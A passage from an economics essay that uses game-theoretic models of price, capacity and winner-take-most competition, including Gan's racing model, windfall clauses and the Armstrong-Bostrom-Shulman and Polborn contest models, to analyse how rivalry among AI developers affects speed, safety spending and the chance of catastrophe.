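(The 37 months come from putting the 3.1 percent share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

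Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points over the common rule. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If the laboratories first count all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger strengthen each other's effects. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger is more easily tempted by any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

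Counting only each other's losses from catastrophe would therefore achieve less in Gan's model than in the runtime game. In the runtime game without spillovers, one bloc's use harms the other only through the risk of catastrophe, so the blocs reach the joint optimum if each gives full weight to the other's losses from it. In Gan's model, laboratories also harm one another by taking the prize. If they gave full weight to each other's losses from catastrophe but none to each other's loss of the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent, as in the second row of the table.

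A weight that also covered the lost prize would do more. Adding one to Gan's equations, which Gan does not do, gives a hurdle of

[Nr + κ(N − 1)π(1 − w)] / [1 + (N − 1)w].

If three laboratories each give the others' losses a weight of w = 0.25, the hurdle falls from about 8.3 to 4.3 percent a month. At w = 1, it equals the common rule's 0.25 percent.

### Assumptions behind the split

Gan's inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, then chooses the value of κ that makes this their equilibrium. The contest makes up most of the hurdle largely because of that step, as Gan acknowledges. Discounting and the uncounted danger supply only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points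 needed, so the contest has to supply the rest.

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for less of the gap. Removing it first closes 69 percent of the gap and removing it second closes 20 percent, for an average of 44 percent. Ignoring the danger to others then accounts for more of the racing than the prize does. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed research share, because even laboratories with no prize to win would go faster than that share implies.

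This lower limit matters because surveys of AI researchers, as Gan reports, give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those figures are not directly comparable with Gan's risk, which assumes a full-speed takeoff and should be higher than an unconditional estimate. Still, someone who accepts the surveys' range even for a full-speed takeoff cannot use Gan's split. The direction of the result is more robust than the percentages, because racing is faster and more dangerous than a common rule in all the reported cases.

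The common rule maximises the laboratories' combined payoff, which leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so it is also not the best outcome for society. Counting the public's losses would favour going even slower, but counting its benefits from better AI would favour going faster.

### Promises and the reasons to break them

Askell and colleagues describe safety in AI development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. They represent it as a game in which each company either develops responsibly or does not. If p is the chance that the other company cooperates, a company should cooperate when

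p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Here a is a developer's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Five changes favour cooperation: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from cooperating together (a higher a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher b), a smaller gain from defecting alone (a lower c) and a worse outcome if both defect (a lower d).

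In the running example, if each bloc must either abstain or run its AI for 40 years, then a = 6, b = 4.0, c = 6.7 and d = 4.5. At w = 0, running the AI gives a bloc a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust is enough for cooperation. Cooperation requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty larger than the 0.7 that a bloc gains by breaking a joint promise to abstain.

A little sympathy can make trust counterproductive. At w = 0.25, a bloc prefers to run if its rival abstains and to abstain if its rival runs, so it abstains only if it thinks the rival has less than about a 28 percent chance of abstaining. Askell and colleagues recognise this exception, which they call an anti-coordination game. At w = 0.5, abstaining is better than running for 40 years whether the rival runs or abstains.

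Sharing the gains also changes the payoffs. Under a windfall clause, proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. In the running example, suppose that each year of use adds 8 percentage points of growth at home and 2 in the rival bloc, instead of all 10 at home. Each bloc then runs for 20 years, as it would with a weight of 0.25. If each shares 40% of its gains, neither runs at all. Sharing has this effect even if neither bloc cares about the other, as long as the gains reach the other side.

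*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Firms in that model can gain speed by giving up safety, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A firm cuts safety more when it regards a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, an attitude termed enmity in the model. The clause makes losing less bad because part of the winner's profit goes to causes that the losers also value to some degree.

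Suppose a rival's victory is half as bad as disaster, a donation is 40 percent as bad, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale, where full safety sets a firm back by 1. Without a clause, the leader chooses a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If all firms pledge about 71 percent of the prize, the leader chooses full safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71. Bova and colleagues find that firms usually gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. Their clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm is bound before the others.

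They also argue that firms would stick to the clause after learning who is ahead, because most would still prefer it to having no clause. But a firm that has already won faces a different choice. The race is over and safety no longer depends on the pledge, so the winner in the example can keep 29 percent of the prize or all of it. The clause makes the race safer only if firms expect the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

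Promises about pace have the same problem. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, because each laboratory would still gain by speeding up. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not limit speed at all. If one laboratory alone kept to the common rule's research share, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds everyone. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect, because laboratories would respond by racing harder. If each had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, the risk would fall only to 54 percent.

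Gan finds that publishing every capability result immediately would slow the race without a limit on research. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so the laboratories would choose the common rule's pace out of self-interest. Real open-source releases come late and leave some research private, so part of the race would remain. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

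When companies keep their promises to each other, an outside body may be enforcing those promises. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions. The threat of retaliation by rivals can sometimes replace a regulator, but only if the companies expect to keep competing and can detect cheating.

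## Price competition and the role of computing capacity

In the models so far, developers and blocs choose how much to run. AI companies, however, usually set a price per token or a monthly fee and let customers decide how much to use. A company that is losing customers can cut its price or release a better model. On this view, companies compete on price and quality, and how much they run depends on how well they compete.

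### Bertrand's objection

Joseph Bertrand raised this objection in 1883, in a review of Cournot's book. In the water market, two firms each sell 30 units at a price of 40, and each unit costs 10. If the firms instead set prices, and either can supply as much as buyers want, firm 1 can win every buyer by cutting its price to 39. It then sells 61 units and its profit rises from 900 to 1,769, while firm 2 sells nothing. Firm 2 can win all the buyers back by charging 38, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches 10, because any lower price would mean a loss.

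At that price the two firms sell 90 units between them and make no profit. Cournot's model produces this outcome only with a very large number of firms. If each unit also does 45 of damage to bystanders, society's net benefit is 900 with two Cournot firms but zero with two Bertrand firms, because the damage from the extra output cancels the entire benefit.

Bertrand's result assumes that buyers care only about price and that each firm can serve every customer it attracts, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

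### Products that buyers can tell apart

Suppose that some buyers prefer one firm's water and will pay a little more for it. Let firm i's sales be

A − pᵢ + θpⱼ,

where pᵢ is its own price, pⱼ is its rival's, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much its sales rise when the rival charges more. With a unit cost of c, the firm earns (pᵢ − c)(A − pᵢ + θpⱼ), and its best price is

pᵢ = (A + c + θpⱼ) / 2.

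Prices are therefore strategic complements, like those of neighbouring petrol stations.

With A = 50, θ = 0.5 and c = 10, total sales at any common price are the same as in the original water market. The firms settle on a price of 40 and sell 30 units each, as in Cournot's model. Someone who saw only the price and sales couldn't tell whether the firms were choosing prices or quantities.

The amounts sold can still move in opposite directions. If firm 2 raises its price to 50, firm 1 raises its own to 42.5. Firm 2's sales fall from 30 to 21.25, and some of its customers switch to firm 1, whose sales rise from 30 to 32.5. Firm 1 replaces almost 30 percent of firm 2's reduction, compared with half in the original market. A developer that restrained itself by charging more could expect its rivals to raise their prices too, but still run their models more.

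### Capacity first, prices second

Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) dropped Bertrand's other assumption in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*. In their game, firms first decide how much to produce, then see each other's decisions, and then compete on price.

In the water market, this means treating the cost of 10 as the cost of building a unit of capacity and assuming that running it costs nothing. Economists solve such a game backwards, starting with the prices. If each firm has built 30 units, both sell everything they have at a price of 40. If firm 1 cuts its price to 39, more buyers want its water but it has none left to sell, so its revenue drops from 1,200 to 1,170. If it charges 41, firm 2 still sells all 30 of its units, and the remaining buyers want only 29 units from firm 1, which then takes in 1,189. Neither firm gains by moving away from 40.

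At the building stage, a firm that builds 31 units while its rival builds 30 earns slightly less than it would with 30, as in Cournot's game. Building far more does not help either, because the firm's revenue against a rival with 30 units peaks when it sells 35, and any capacity beyond that only adds to its costs. Both firms therefore build 30, which is Cournot's outcome. Kreps and Scheinkman proved that, under mild assumptions about demand, no other outcome is an equilibrium. Yin and Ng (1997) also found Cournot-like outcomes when the products differ.

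If developers commit to computing capacity before they set prices, capacity is the quantity in Cournot's model, and their posting prices doesn't count against the model.

### Who gets served when a firm is full

The calculation for a price of 41 depends on which buyers the firm at full capacity turns away. Kreps and Scheinkman's result requires "efficient rationing", in which the buyers who value the water most get the cheaper units and the higher-priced firm is left with those who value it least. Under "proportional rationing", the cheaper units go to a random sample of everyone willing to pay the lower price.

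Suppose firm 2 charges 40 and firm 1 charges 50. Under efficient rationing, firm 1 sells 20 units. Under proportional rationing, firm 2 can serve only half of the buyers who want its water, so firm 1 sells half of the 50 units demanded at its price, or 25. Firm 1 then earns 1,250, more than the 1,200 it would earn by staying at 40, so the Cournot outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

Davidson and Deneckere (1986), in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, concluded that Cournot's outcome is unlikely when firms choose capacity before price. They found that such markets tend to be more competitive than Cournot's model predicts and to have firms of unequal size that randomise their prices.

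Later models don't require choosing a rationing rule. In Moreno and Ubeda's *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield the Cournot outcome* (2006), each firm names the lowest price it will accept, and all of them then sell at a single market price, as generators do in Spain's wholesale electricity market. The result is Cournot's outcome, but the game becomes Bertrand's if firms can build capacity instantly. *Bertrand and the long run* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2016) lets firms offer each customer a personal price, and the result is more competitive than Cournot's. AI companies post their own prices rather than selling through a common market, so Moreno and Ubeda's model fits them poorly. Burguet and Sákovics's model would suit sales to large customers who negotiate their own contracts.

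Efficient rationing is a hard assumption to defend for AI services. In many markets resale could produce it, because people who bought cheap units could sell them to those who value them more, but customers can't resell tokens. Usage limits only roughly direct capacity to the customers who value it most. Subscribers on a more expensive plan get more use, but two subscribers on the same plan face the same limit even if one has urgent work and the other has only casual uses. An AI market with scarce capacity would therefore probably be somewhat more competitive than Cournot's model implies.

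### Token prices and margins

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek entered at $0.14 in May 2024, when, according to the paper, competition began to drive faster price cuts. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

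Such steep price falls are weak evidence for either Bertrand or Cournot competition, because costs fell too and both models can produce steep falls when costs drop. In the linear water market, if the unit cost drops from 10 to 1, Bertrand's price also drops from 10 to 1, while Cournot's drops only from 40 to 34. But if buyers always spend 4,000 in total, two Cournot firms charge twice their unit cost, so the price falls from 20 to 2, the same 90 percent as the cost. An earlier version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), suggests that AI customers behave somewhat like this. Its preliminary estimates of the short-run price elasticity are just above one, so a 1 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 percent and leaves spending almost unchanged.

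Margins for each model would be better evidence, but they aren't published. The most useful evidence available comes from open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and host. Companies that host the same open model sell nearly the same product, so their prices should be fairly close to the cost of running it. Demirer and colleagues found that open models are about 90 percent cheaper than closed models of equal measured intelligence. If a closed model costs no more to run, at least nine-tenths of its price is margin. Even if it costs five times as much, the margin is at least half the price. The developer still has to pay for training out of that margin. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million.

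In Cournot's model, the average margin equals the sum of the firms' squared market shares divided by the elasticity of demand. In the water market, this gives 0.5 divided by 0.67, or 75 percent, which matches a price of 40 and a cost of 10. For AI, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the sum of squared shares fell from 0.46 in early 2023 to 0.21 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. With an elasticity near one, the model predicts an average margin of about 20 percent for early 2026. The inputs are rough, but margins on closed models appear to be well above that, which suggests that buyers see real differences between the products.

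Buyers' choices support this reading. In Demirer and colleagues' data, open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent even though they were much cheaper. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps commonly use several models at once, which would make it easier for a cheaper rival to win their business. But his data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models through one connection, so its users probably switch more readily than most. Most firms in Demirer and colleagues' study, which also covers Microsoft's Azure cloud service, concentrated their use on a single model.

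*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes providers as competing on quality, speed and the difficulty of switching as well as on price. A customer that switches may have to rewrite the connections between the model and its software tools, so a provider can keep its margin even when rivals charge less per token. Cheap open models still put pressure on prices in the middle of the market. In an economic model reported in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, the users who value AI least switch to the open alternative, those who value it most stay with the premium product, and the closed provider does best by lowering its prices for the users in between.

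*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open models will drive prices towards running costs while developers' fixed costs remain enormous. This is the Bertrand outcome, except that developers also have training costs, which they could never recover by selling at running cost. Flagship models don't clearly show this price decline yet, since *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds no steady fall in their prices. However, the paper counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price fell far enough would no longer be counted.

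### Usage limits and rented chips

In spring 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' session allowances run out faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* quotes the company as expecting about 7 percent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Infobae's *Claude ajusta sus límites de uso* (2026) reported that demand had outgrown the company's computing capacity. This is the clearest evidence for the capacity model, because a company that can't serve the customers it would win gains little by undercutting its rivals.

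The shortage depended on the time of day. Anthropic had doubled its off-peak usage limits in March, according to PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers*, and computing power left unused at night can't be saved for the next morning. Capacity may therefore limit sales at peak hours, while price competition matters more for the rest of the day. Anthropic dealt with the shortage by limiting use, whereas a firm at capacity in Kreps and Scheinkman's game would raise its price until demand matched its capacity.

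Their result also requires capacity to stay fixed once firms start to compete on price. Data centres are slow to build, but developers can sometimes add capacity much faster through deals with other companies. Anthropic has signed capacity deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* reports that it expected a deal with SpaceX to provide more than 300 megawatts, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, "within the month". Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and removed the tool's peak-hour reduction. It also raised the limit for the lowest tier of customers who connect their own software to its Opus models, from 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens a minute.

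The chips were in a data centre originally built for xAI, a rival developer, so the deal gave one developer more capacity without adding to the world's total. Renting weakens the assumption of fixed capacity more for a single firm than for the whole industry in a given month.

How much this matters depends on what capacity costs at short notice. Suppose the two water firms could rent extra capacity at 25 a unit after seeing each other's prices. At any price above 25, a firm would gain by undercutting its rival and renting enough capacity to serve the new customers. The price would settle at 25, between Bertrand's 10 and Cournot's 40, and the firms would sell 75 units in total.

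Developers can also get more tokens out of the chips they have. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* reports that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, makes models run two to three times as fast. Infobae notes that Anthropic's Opus can need up to five times the resources of its smaller Sonnet model for similar tasks, so moving users to Sonnet frees capacity. Committing to a number of chips therefore fixes a developer's computing power but not how many tokens it will sell.

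Capacity-constrained Cournot fits best for leading closed models at busy times, while Bertrand fits best for companies that host the same open model and have spare chips. At quieter times, closed models are closer to a market with differentiated products. A model that combined these features would let developers compete on price and quality within the limits of their data centres. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) comes close, since its providers choose prices and research spending subject to the capacity of their computing clusters. Capacity seems the better guide to total runtime over the next year or two, because developers earn nothing from idle chips.

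### Capability first, prices second

A developer can also choose how capable its model should be before setting a price. Gui and Dai (2026) study this choice in *Power Couple?*, using a model of AI and renewable energy. A government decides how much renewable capacity to make available, and developers then choose a capability level, x, between 0 and 1. Customers' willingness to pay is proportional to x^λ, and the energy a developer needs is proportional to x^(1+α). When willingness to pay rises at least as fast as energy use (λ ≥ 1 + α), a single developer may choose frontier capability even if some of the power has to come from fossil fuels.

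With two developers, prices depend on how far apart their capabilities are. Take a market where the keenest customer would pay 100 for a frontier model and other customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Gui and Dai's formulas give these prices:

| Rival's model, as a share of the leader's value | Leader's price | Rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 50 | – |
| 50% | 28.6 | 7.1 |
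| 90% | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the developers' AI models are equally good, the developers again undercut each other as in Bertrand competition, and the price falls to zero because the analysis assumes that serving another customer costs nothing. A developer that catches up with its rival therefore eliminates much of the profit margin it hoped to share.

Competition lowers the return to capability and makes developers more sensitive to energy costs. With two developers in a market of intermediate size, at least one runs entirely on renewable power. In a large enough market, both operate at the frontier and use some fossil fuel. One of Gui and Dai's calibrations puts that threshold at a market potential of $170.5 billion. They solved the two-developer case numerically because the equations have no general solution.

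In Gui and Dai's model, a second developer can reduce the incentive to build more capable systems, whereas a second seller in Cournot's market always raises total output. That difference would matter if danger depended mainly on the most advanced system. But the model can't be used to predict runtime, because its developers have no capacity limit and their energy costs depend on capability, not on how many customers they serve. The harm it covers is carbon emissions, which the government takes into account and the developers ignore.

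### Adding the danger

The price of a token reflects what buyers will pay and what the token costs to produce. It doesn't measure the danger of how the token is used. A million tokens used to sort invoices may cost the same as a million used to help someone break into a power company's network, and a developer's internal use has no price. Either model of competition therefore needs a separate term for risk.

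The same risk term affects the two models very differently. Suppose that each unit sold by either water firm adds to a shared danger, costing each firm 15 in expected losses. In Cournot's model, firm 1 now maximises (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁ − 15(q₁ + q₂). Each firm cuts its sales from 30 to 25, and the price rises to 40.

In Bertrand's model, the price stays at 10 and the firms still sell 90 units. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes customers who would otherwise have bought from the rival, so it adds almost nothing to the danger. Neither firm's fear for its own survival therefore affects the outcome, however large the expected loss. If the firms must build capacity first and rationing is efficient, the Cournot result of 25 units each returns, because a firm that builds less capacity then reduces total output.

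This comparison assumes that a unit is equally dangerous whichever firm sells it. If a firm could win customers by spending less on safety, taking business from a rival would increase the danger as well.

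## Contests in which the winner takes most of the prize

Cournot's spring owners share a market, and an owner who sells a little less than a rival earns only a little less. But in an AI race, the first developer to build a very powerful system may gain most of its value, in which case a lead of a few months could matter more than how much any developer runs in total. Economists call this a contest, a game in which effort raises a player's chance of winning a prize or its share of the prize. In Gan's model, rivalry for the prize was the largest reason laboratories hurried.

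Developers in a contest may also give up safety to gain speed. The danger then depends on how closely matched they are, how much they dislike losing, and how many of them there are, though the effect of their number differs between models.

### A race decided by the highest score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the race model to which Bova and colleagues later added a windfall clause. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, x, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus x. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability x and otherwise causes a disaster.

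A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Enmity, e, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety x, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than x − Δ. Winning that way is worth about x − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)x. The leader wants the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the follower to overtake, so it raises x until the follower is indifferent:

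x − Δ = (1 − e)x.

This gives x = Δ/e, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, as in the windfall example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower's payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

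The model has no equivalent of total output in Cournot competition, and risk depends only on the gap between the teams. Two excellent teams that are 0.2 apart take the same risk as two mediocre ones with the same gap. If the lead halves to 0.1, the winner's safety halves to 0.2, and if the teams are equal, the winner takes no precautions.

### Undercutting on safety

The leader's problem resembles that of a firm with a cost advantage in a price war. Suppose the two water firms compete on price, with unit costs of 10 for firm 1 and 20 for firm 2. Firm 1 charges just under 20, sells about 80 units and makes a profit of about 800. Firm 2 sells nothing, but its cost still determines the price, just as the losing team's willingness to cut corners determines the winner's safety.

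If firm 2's cost rose above 55, firm 1 could ignore firm 2 and charge the monopoly price. Similarly, a team with a lead of at least e can ignore its follower and choose full safety.

Unlike a firm that loses a price war, which doesn't care how low the winning price is, a team that loses the AI race still suffers if the winner causes a disaster. So the follower in the example won't go below a safety level of 0.2. It would rather lose to a team with a 40 percent chance of success than win with a chance of success below 20 percent. It would cut its safety to zero, as a firm cuts its price to cost, only at e = 1.

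Safety levels are strategic complements in this race, at least for the leader. If the follower cuts its safety by 0.05, the leader has to cut its own by 0.05 to stay ahead. By contrast, in the running example without spillovers, a bloc's runtime didn't depend on its rival's.

Armstrong and colleagues' rule for choosing the winner is extreme, because even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) assumed instead that a better score makes a team more likely to win, but not certain to. They found that races are generally more dangerous when small leads are more decisive, since cutting corners then increases a team's chance of winning by more. If luck plays a large part in who reaches powerful AI first, the formula x = Δ/e probably overstates the danger of a close race.

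### Jones's payoffs in the same race

Currie's race combines this contest with the payoffs from Jones's model. The winner uses 139 years' worth of AI, while the optimum is 40 years' worth. The follower can win only by using enough more AI than the leader to make up for its late start.

The 139 years follow from the point at which the follower gives up. Making up a lead of 1.8 years at a hazard of 1 percent a year adds a risk of about 1.8 percent of losing everything. It spares the follower the loser's 30 percent cut in consumption (b = 0.3), which is worth 0.36 in log utility. The risk and the benefit balance when utility is about 20, because 1.8 percent of 20 is 0.36. Utility starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 a year, so it reaches that level after about 139 years.

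Although only the winner's use creates any risk in this race, the chance of survival is 25 percent, compared with 45 percent when two Cournot blocs run for 40 years each.

These numbers come from an unreviewed draft, which misprints survival chances of 25 and 67 percent as 0.25% and 0.67%. In Jones's formula every year of use adds growth, but the calculation leaves out the growth that the follower would get from its own extra 1.8 years. Leaving it out would be right if those years only brought the follower level with the leader. Including that growth raises the leader's use to about 239 years and lowers the chance of survival to 9 percent. The draft is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the result than for its size.

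### More teams and more information

In races with more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability matter a lot compared with the time saved by skipping precautions. They solve the race for teams that know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's.

The case with no information has the simplest algebra. All teams choose the same safety, x, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth ex, so the gain is dex/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by d, but only if this team wins, so its expected cost is d/n. The gain equals the cost at

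x = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if that number is 1 or more. Each additional team lowers the cost of cutting corners, because a team that probably won't win has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
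| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the best team's lead over the second best. That lead averages 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

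In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on μ and e. In Emery and colleagues' less decisive races, publishing capabilities is often safer than leaving each team to know only its own, because teams that learn they are far apart in capability compete less.

### Speed and safety from one budget

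In Armstrong and colleagues' race, luck determines capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead model how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe, or "doom".

A small example with similar ingredients shows how this can happen, though it is much simpler than their model. Let the chance that a firm's AGI causes doom equal the share of its resources that it puts into speed. The prize is worth 1 to the winner, doom costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. If the whole pool went into speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 30 percent a year. The equilibrium then depends on the number of firms:

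| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and chance of doom | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 27% | −0.09 |

In this example, when more than three firms compete, every firm would be better off if AGI were impossible, yet none of them wants to quit. If one of the six firms stopped, it would lose its chance at the prize but could still be destroyed by a rival's AGI, so its expected payoff would fall from −0.09 to −0.16. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the study, gives the same explanation in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result for the timing of deployment.

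In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if the market is above it. In the example, a tenfold increase in every firm's resources lowers the chance of doom from 23 to 21 percent with two firms, leaves it at 25 percent with three and raises it from 27 to 29 percent with six.

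Impatience explains the change of direction in the example. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, which gives them one reason to spend on speed. That reason weakens once they are rich enough for AGI to arrive quickly anyway, so they can spend more on safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI want to delay it, which gives them a reason to spend less on speed. That reason also weakens when AGI is coming soon whatever they do, so they spend more on speed.

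A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms, even while delaying it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room to pursue safety as well as capability. In the study's model, adding a cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some cases, so the effect of a new competitor depends partly on how it uses its resources.

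### The most reckless player

One of the three economists had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the atomic bomb. Physicists on the American project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hitler had a similar fear, according to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. Igniting the atmosphere would have killed both sides, but only one side could win the war with the bomb.

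In Polborn's model, each player decides how few restrictions to place on its technology. Call that choice z, for recklessness. A catastrophe happens if the highest z chosen by anyone passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. This is a frontier hazard, since the other players' systems add nothing to the danger. If there is no catastrophe, player i wins the prize with probability

zᵢ^α / (z₁^α + … + z_N^α),

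where N is the number of players and α measures how much an advantage counts. A player that is 10 percent more reckless than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time if α is 3, and 95 percent of the time if α is 30. A catastrophe gives everyone −1, losing gives 0 and winning gives π. At π = 0.1, a player would accept at most a 9 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for certain victory.

Anyone below the highest z can loosen its restrictions up to that level without adding to the danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. All players therefore end up equally reckless, even if some care much less about the prize. How reckless they are depends on whichever player values the prize most, because that player is the first to be tempted above the common level. If the risk rises in proportion to z, the odds of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium are

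(N − 1)απ / (N(N + π)) to 1,

with π taken from the player who values the prize most.

With α = 3 and two players who each value the prize at π = 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent. If one of them values the prize at 0.5 instead, the chance rises to 23 percent. The more cautious player accepts this because holding back alone would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. If both value the prize at 0.1 but α is 30, the chance is 42 percent. Neither player would take a 10 percent risk for certain victory, but competition leads both to accept a 42 percent risk for an even chance of winning.

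A third player who also values the prize at 0.1 would lower the risk from 6.7 percent to 6.1 percent, and with ten players it would be 2.6 percent. Polborn proves that the risk is highest with two players whenever no player's π exceeds 1, which means that none would accept an even gamble between winning and catastrophe. A single developer would take no risk, since it would win the prize anyway.

This result supports having more AI developers less strongly than it seems to, because it holds the most eager player's π fixed. Real newcomers may want the prize more than anyone already competing. If the third player values it at 0.5, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 22 percent. Adding players makes it more likely that at least one will want the prize that strongly.

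The numbers also apply only to the safest equilibrium. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium as well, because one player's restraint has no effect if the others show none. Polborn follows earlier work in treating the safest equilibrium as the natural one for players to settle on. This is more plausible for two governments that talk to each other than for ten companies, any one of which can undo the others' restraint.

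### Whose recklessness causes the catastrophe

The models differ on how the number of players affects risk, mainly because they make different assumptions about whose system is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Polborn assumes that every player has a product in use by the time the contest is decided, so the most reckless player determines the level of danger even if it loses.

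Changing only this assumption in Polborn's example reverses the answer. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule, still with α = 3 and π = 0.1. The last column comes from a variation on the model and is not one of Polborn's results.

| Players | Most reckless system sets the danger | Only the winner's system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 18% |
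| 10 | 2.6% | 20% |

In both columns, additional rivals reduce what a player gains from being slightly more reckless. Among equal players, the effect on the chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.09 with ten. The columns differ in when the player bears the extra risk. If the most reckless system determines the danger, a player that exceeds the others bears the extra risk whether or not it wins. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", however many others die too. If only the winner's system is dangerous, the player bears the extra risk only when it wins, which happens half the time with two players and a tenth of the time with ten. The expected extra risk then falls faster than the gain, so recklessness grows as players are added.

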